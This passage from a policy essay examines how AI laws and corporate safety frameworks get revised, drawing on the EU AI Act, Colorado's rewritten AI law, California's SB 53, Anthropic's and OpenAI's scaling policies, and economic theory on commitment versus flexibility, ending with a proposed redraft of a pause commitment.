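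Lawmakers justified the new ban separately, saying that systems that undress people in photographs had spread since the Act passed. This change in the facts led to a stricter rule on about four months' notice.

### The revoked executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Department of Commerce when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to report their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with dozens of others. He gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he signed a second order, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and told officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with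 the new policy.

The new president pointed to no new evidence about the dangers of AI. The four justices in *State Farm* would have thought an election reason enough to reconsider, but an agency would still have had to explain the conclusion it reached.

Companies had probably spent little on the reporting system, because Commerce proposed detailed rules for it in September 2024 and never finalized them. Federal agencies had done much more, appointing chief AI officers and listing their uses of AI. The revocation came with no transition period, but a surprising amount of this work survived. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the old guidance for agencies but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's legislators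 later put the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into SB 53, a state law that a president can't revoke by executive order.

### Colorado's three start dates

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session agreed only to delay the law until June 2026.

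The governor then set up a working group. In March 2026 it released a proposal that legislators adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile xAI challenged the law with support from the US Department of Justice, and a federal court stayed its enforcement in April. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

The old law would have made companies take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year. The new one drops these duties and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated tool has materially influenced a decision, keep records, and let people correct errors and appeal. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)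 noted that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

The old law never came into force, so nobody had learned from experience that it worked badly. The court case was new, but the governor had had doubts since the day he signed the law. Changed facts therefore give weaker support for revision here than in the other two cases, although legislators were entitled to decide that they had simply passed a bad law.

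Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act is also the clearest case of wasted preparation. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) told businesses that had prepared for the June date that they had prepared for the wrong thing. Some of the work carries over, since a company still has to know which of its tools make or influence decisions about people. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised employers to start there, and they had more than seven months to adjust. Even so, the businesses that relied on the law as passed did worst. A company that prepares to obey a law on the books is doing what a government should want, and is in a much better position than one that counts on lax enforcement. That holds even if the governor's reservations could be seen as a warning, like the Supreme Court's public doubts before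 *Janus*, which had warned the unions.

### Planning for change in the law itself

One way legislators can build revision into a law is with a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose any needed amendments. The European Union cited the annual review when it added the ban on fake intimate images. California's SB 53 has a smaller version. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

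Legislators can also delegate some updating to a body that moves faster. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses and adjust the computing threshold at which providers of general-purpose models take on extra duties. Each change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The statute also requires something close to a special justification for loosening, since the Commission can remove a high-risk use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

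An expiry date, or sunset clause, goes further, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 the ban ended without a vote to repeal it. Sunset clauses suit emergency powers, which governments are reluctant to give up, but they suit safety rules badly because opponents only have to prevent a vote on renewal. The AI Act uses the opposite default for the Commission's delegated powers, which last five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to report on these powers nine months before each period ends, so they get some review even though renewal is automatic.

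Critics of planned revision say that companies will wait if they know a rule is under review. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows that waiting can be rational. Suppose it costs *C* to prepare for a law now, and a late start would add *L* to the bill. If *p* is the chance that legislators scrap the requirement first, the expected costs are:

preparing now: *C*

waiting: (1 − *p*)(*C* + *L*)

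Waiting is cheaper if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*C* + *L*), which is about 23 percent when *C* is $1 million and *L* is $300,000. After Colorado's first postponement, with the governor still asking for changes, many companies could reasonably have put *p* higher than that.

Legislators can amend any law at any time, whether or not it has a review clause. Neither Colorado's rewrite nor the EU's new timetable came from a scheduled review of the whole law, and the AI Act's first such review was still three years away. With a review clause, companies at least know when to expect changes and what they may concern. The clause also encourages waiting less if the review comes after the rule has taken effect, because a company that waits is then breaking the law. Regulators could discourage waiting further by promising that anyone who complies early won't have to redo the work for some years. The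 objection about waiting applies much more strongly to repeated postponement just before a rule starts, because companies learn from it that preparing on time is a mistake.

### When the law enforces a company's own document

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. A developer can therefore reduce some of its duties under the law by editing its framework, which a bank can't do by editing its own handbook.

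A company can also write a weak framework to begin with. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Anthropic's separate compliance document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to such policies. On this account, the promises California can enforce are much vaguer than the voluntary ones.

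A company can get a similar result by reinterpreting its own rules. In February 2026, about a month after the Californian law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the high level for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Nobody outside the company was responsible for settling the question before the release.

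The law limits this freedom in some ways. The framework must cover subjects listed in the statute, including how the developer sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The developer must also explain material changes and not mislead the public. Nothing in the law suggests that an edit excuses an earlier breach. But a developer can comply with all of this and still lower its standards, as long as it does so openly.

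Gallagher wants minimum standards, independent checks and some barrier to weakening a framework. The model is financial auditing, in which an expert body overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and competing, government-licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball defends the Californian approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards.

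Ball is probably right about technical standards, but lawmakers don't need technical knowledge to decide who may lower a standard and how quickly. They could require advance notice of any weakening, or keep the old framework in force for models already in training. If they made standards harder to weaken in this way, they would also have to set a minimum, or companies would promise even less at the start.

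The FDA already uses a more flexible arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the agency's "predetermined change control plans" for devices that continue to change after they go on sale. In the plan, the manufacturer states what it expects to change and how it will test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it needs permission for any others. An AI developer could likewise get advance approval for routine updates to its tests but still need a regulator's consent to drop a safeguard.

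The Digital Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office make a company's commitments binding if the company offers them during an investigation of certain AI systems, mainly those built on the company's own general-purpose model. A company that breaks them faces fines and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. If the facts behind the decision change materially, the company can ask the office to reopen the case, but it can't release itself by publishing a new version of its commitments.

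## Writing a commitment that can be changed only for good reasons

A company doesn't need a regulator's permission to change a voluntary commitment, so its own rules have to prevent bad changes while still allowing good ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for central banks, pensions and trade treaties, and much of what they found applies to safety frameworks.

### Why freedom to choose later can backfire

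*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a well-informed government with good intentions can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses. Once people have built there, the best thing the government can do is protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for flood defences that would have been unnecessary if people had believed it would refuse to provide them.

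The government treats the houses as a fact when it chooses, although people built them only because they expected it to choose dams. Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation has the same problem:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below its natural rate by causing more inflation than people expect. But people who know about this temptation will expect the inflation, so the difference in brackets falls to zero, and the country gets higher prices and no extra jobs.

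Something similar can happen inside an AI company. Suppose it promises not to release a powerful model without a particular safeguard, but its staff expect it to release the model anyway. Engineers with other deadlines then have little reason to build the safeguard. When the model is ready and the safeguard isn't, releasing the model may really be the best option left, even if everyone has been honest.

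Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that people could easily see when a policymaker broke one, and institutions that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could set monetary and budget rules that took effect only after two years. That wait would be far too long for AI, where a test can be obsolete within a year. A company that writes rules for models that don't exist yet also needs a way to change them when it has guessed wrong.

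Economists later proposed a compromise for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts some harm to itself. That harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal except after an extreme shock, so the banker can be strict in ordinary times but gives way after such a shock to avoid dismissal. In theory, this arrangement works better than either a rigid rule or no rule.

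### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates what a revision procedure has to achieve. Suppose a promise has a 20 percent chance of becoming harmful, in which case keeping it causes a loss of 10. In the other 80 percent of cases the promise is still useful, but half the time the company is tempted to drop it, which would cause a loss of 6. The three options to compare are a ban on revision, complete freedom to revise, and a procedure that stops 80 percent of bad revisions but also 25 percent of good ones.

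| Rule | Expected loss from keeping a harmful promise | Expected loss from dropping a useful one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Free revision | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Revision procedure | 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.48 | 0.98 |

The procedure is better than a ban as long as running it adds less than 1.02 to the expected loss. But it has to stop a larger share of bad revisions than of good ones. If it stopped 80 percent of both, the expected loss would be 1.6 + 0.48, or 2.08, which is slightly worse than never revising.

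Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it isn't accurate to describe Anthropic's policy as something the company can revise at any time, because the rewrite took a long and effortful year. He would like some friction in future revisions, though somewhat less. The year of work shows that revision was difficult, but not that the difficulty mainly hindered bad revisions. In the middle of that year, Anthropic narrowed its insider standard eight days before releasing a model.

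### What an exit should cost

One way to separate good revisions from bad ones is to charge the company for each revision. Suppose dropping the promise is worth 8 to the company when the promise has become harmful, and 5 when the company is only tempted. If the charge is 6, the company will revise only in the first case. If that case has a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is only 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, even if the charge benefits no one.

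*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies this idea to treaties. Most trade agreements have an escape clause that lets a government temporarily protect an industry without leaving the agreement. Under the main world trade rules, a government that uses the clause must compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods.

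In their model, political pressure to break the agreement varies unpredictably. A government that accepts a set penalty can escape its obligations for a period and then return. It does this when it would gain more from breaking the agreement than it would lose from the penalty, and otherwise it keeps its promise. If the penalty is too small, governments escape constantly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is so large that a government would rather leave for good than accept it, a severe surge in political pressure ends the cooperation. The other governments must also be able to see the government accept the penalty, so that they know it still intends to cooperate.

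Governments also look for the easiest way to set a commitment aside. Besides the escape clause, trade rules allow duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, and a government that imposes these duties doesn't owe compensation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments had invoked the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. American industries brought only 92 cases under the main US escape clause between 1975 and 1990.

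An AI company can also easily avoid a rule by reinterpreting it instead of amending it, as OpenAI did when it decided that its misalignment safeguards didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves releases and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. A company that makes amendments harder should therefore publish any interpretation that relaxes a rule and put it through the same procedure as an amendment.

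A financial penalty probably wouldn't deter a leading developer much. California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny beside the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Delaying the next model is a more serious penalty, and outsiders can see whether the company does it. But the penalty can't be too severe. A government that abandons a trade treaty loses access to other countries' markets, while a company that scraps a voluntary framework loses mainly its reputation. If the penalty for using the exit is worse than that loss, the company will scrap the framework.

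### When no price works

A price on revisions fails to separate good changes from bad ones when the bad ones are worth more to the developer. For example, a developer may gain far more by dropping a rule that blocks its best model than by dropping a test that is no longer useful. Suppose the bad revision is now worth 12 to the developer and the good one is still worth 8. A price below 8 stops neither revision, and a price above 12 stops both. A price of 10 is worst, because it stops the good revision and lets the bad one through, for an expected loss of 2.0 + 2.4, or 4.4, before counting the price itself.

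Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, found a similar limit for people who are saving for retirement. A saver will learn later how urgently they need money now, and nobody else can check. They will also be tempted to spend too much whatever they learn. In the model, a number β measures how much weight the tempted saver gives to the future, where 1 means no temptation. Spending now is worth θ<sub>low</sub> in an ordinary year and θ<sub>high</sub> in an urgent one. The saver should have no choice between the two cases if:

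β ≤ θ<sub>low</sub> ÷ θ<sub>high</sub>

If money is worth 1.5 times as much in an urgent year, the limit is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Below it, a tempted saver in an ordinary year wants to spend more than even an urgent need would justify, so they would take any option designed for emergencies. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected other results in the original paper by showing that the best rule can include a deliberately wasteful penalty. But a penalty still doesn't help below the limit, because one large enough to deter a tempted saver in an ordinary year would also make the extra spending not worthwhile in an urgent year.

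Amador and colleagues found that when people have a wide range of possible needs, the best rule is often to set a minimum amount to save and leave them free to save more. For a safety framework, this suggests a fixed minimum of protection that the company can exceed.

They also point out that the conflict disappears if an outsider can verify the saver's need, because the rule can then depend on the need itself. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied the case where checking is expensive and found that, if an audit is cheap enough, people should be free to act up to a limit and need an audit to go beyond it. It is never best to audit everyone. The audit also restrains people who don't ask for one, because they can't get more by pretending to have a greater need. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe world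 trade rules that work in much the same way. Governments choose their tariffs freely below a cap and have to prove their circumstances to exceed it.

Halac and Yared assume for most of their analysis that the audit reveals the truth perfectly. Nobody can promise a perfect audit of a dangerous capability, but a fallible reviewer can still be useful. In the worked example, a reviewer who wrongly blocked half of all good revisions would still be better than a ban if they blocked more than about 58 percent of the bad ones.

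### Sorting promises by how firm they should be

These results suggest that a company should decide how firm each promise is before writing it, and say so in the text.

| Kind of promise | What belongs in it | What the company needs in order to loosen it | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Safeguards that already work at a reasonable cost | Evidence that the replacement is at least as good | Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
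| Conditional rule | What the company will do if a model reaches a threshold | A good reason, which an outsider has checked | OpenAI's rule that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development |
| Stated goal | Work whose cost or value is still uncertain | A public explanation | Anthropic's goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties |

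Anthropic words its fixed minimum quite well. The details may change, but it promises "equally or more robust measures over time", and the filters have to be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which gives a reviewer something to compare them with. The commitment is weaker on timing, because Anthropic promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports, so readers might learn about a replacement months after it happened. It would be better to publish a comparison of the old and new safeguards before removing the old one.

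A minimum also has to be worth having, unlike xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty.

The obvious way to abuse the three categories is to call every burdensome promise a goal. A company can prevent this by holding a move to a weaker category to the same requirements as any other loosening of a commitment.

### Rules for loosening a promise

A company first needs to know which changes count as loosening. The simplest test is whether the new text allows anything that the old text forbade. If so, the stricter procedure applies to that part, even if the rest of the revision adds safeguards. Officers should be able to tighten a rule at once.

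The commitment should also list in advance the evidence that would justify changing it. Germany's rules on government borrowing show how to make such a list more precise. As Halac and Yared note, until 2010 the government could exceed its limit in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. Since then it has been allowed to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside its control and has a major effect on its finances. Parliament has to approve both the exception and a plan for paying down the excess. An AI company could adopt all of these conditions, including the requirement that it didn't cause the emergency and the plan for returning to the old standard.

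No list of reasons will be complete, so the company also needs a way to act on ones it didn't foresee. It could set stricter requirements for those changes, such as a longer notice period and an outside review.

Anthropic's current rules allow it to publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. Sixty days' notice would be reasonable. Critics of a revision could have 30 days to comment, as outside reviewers of a Risk Report do now, and the company could take another 30 to answer them. If an old rule is causing serious harm in the meantime, the company could suspend it briefly, as long as the suspension expires automatically.

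Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers and any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. But when Anthropic changes the policy itself, the board only has to consult the trust. Oddly, this means the trust can block such a report but can't block a revision that abolishes the reports. A small edit requiring the trust's approval for any loosening of the policy would fix this.

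Board members and trustees may not know enough to judge a technical argument, which is one reason to have an outside reviewer as well. Anthropic has already described suitable criteria for one. The people who do the review can't have a financial interest in the company, or relatives, partners or housemates there, and reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. These reviewers currently examine Risk Reports but not changes to the policy.

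A ban on loosening a rule while a model is under review needs careful wording. A large developer nearly always has some model in testing, so if the ban covered the whole document, the company could almost never revise it. Prospective overruling, in which a new rule applies only to later models, avoids this problem.

Finally, the company should say what will replace any safeguard it drops, or admit that nothing will. Even just having to explain a change can influence whether a company makes it. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic's staff discussed changes to its filters, people often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update to the company's safeguards report. He liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't forbid them.

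### Binding rules or public goals

Karnofsky would turn most promises into goals. He argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. Otherwise, staff may neglect more important work, follow the wording of the rule while ignoring its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and thinks this balance produces more safety in the long run than uncompromising rules.

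He also thinks people misunderstand why the old RSP worked when it did. In his view, it worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had publicly declared a goal. Anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance and might have to explain themselves to senior staff. A public goal can have the same effect without the threat of a pause, because missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews.

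For each goal in its safety roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was possible. It also asked when it might regret the promise. Companies should ask these questions about binding rules too. Asking them would have exposed the trouble with protecting model weights from states much earlier.

Critics answer that goals do little to constrain a company once they become hard or expensive to meet. Missing a goal is about as embarrassing whether meeting it would have taken a week of work or cost a billion dollars, so embarrassment is least likely to change the company's decision when the most is at stake. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they call grading its own homework. They suggest firmer promises that would burden the company relatively little, such as a minimum level of staff or spending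 for the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before the company releases a model above a certain capability. Karnofsky concedes that the new penalty is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, and says people inside Anthropic have debated whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

The early record doesn't settle the argument. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals. It had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which is how a roadmap should work. But neither goal required holding back a model, so Anthropic met both without facing the kind of choice the critics have in mind.

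Karnofsky is probably right about research and engineering, where nobody knows in advance what will succeed and a binding promise would encourage people to aim low. The critics are right about decisions to stop, because stopping is always expensive. A company can also make a missed research goal trigger a binding requirement. For example, if a safeguard on its roadmap is more than three months late, the board could have to vote publicly before the next major release. This penalty is small enough for a company to accept in advance, and it would make a missed goal harder to ignore.

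### Redrafting the old pause commitment

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That sentence leaves open how long a pause could last, what evidence could end it and who would check. An alternative might read:

> 1. We will keep our ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, for every model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Before we replace a protection, we will publish evidence that the new one works at least as well.
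> 2. If a model crosses a higher threshold, or we can't show that it is below one, we will not release it or train a more capable model until the safeguards we have listed for that threshold are working.
> 3. After 90 days, we may end this pause without those safeguards only if an independent reviewer has examined our evidence and publicly confirms one of two reasons. Either new tests show that the danger is much smaller than we assumed, or a competitor is already using a comparable model with weaker safeguards and our going ahead would add little to the risk.
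> 4. At least 60 days before we change this policy to allow something it now forbids, we will publish the new text, a full list of changes and our reasons. Our board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the change. Models already in safety testing will stay under the old text.
> 5. If a rule is causing serious harm, the board and the trust may together suspend it for up to 30 days. We will announce the suspension the same day.
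> 6. We may strengthen a safeguard at any time.

The first clause is a fixed minimum, and the second is a conditional rule. In the third, the 90 days make exit harder and the reviewer judges the reasons for it, since the added difficulty alone might not be enough at the higher thresholds. Under the fourth, Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.0 by 26 December 2025 for it to take effect on 24 February. This would have been easy, since staff had seen near-final drafts for at least three months by then.

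Anthropic might object that even 90 days is a long time to stop alone when its rivals are only a few months behind. The disadvantage is real but limited. The company accepted a delay of at least six weeks in November 2026 without any such rule, and the waiting period Amodei wants in law could be as long as 90 days. Finding a reviewer whom both Anthropic and its critics would trust is a harder problem, and the company would have to solve it before making the promise.

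Critics could object that some competitor will nearly always have weaker safeguards, so the third clause amounts to a 90-day pause followed by an announcement. That may be true for dangers that a rival's model has already created. The objection is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control. Each such model adds a separate risk, and the reviewer would have to say publicly that this one added little. The redraft promises less than version 2.2 did, but Anthropic would find it much harder to drop the commitment without giving outsiders a chance to object.
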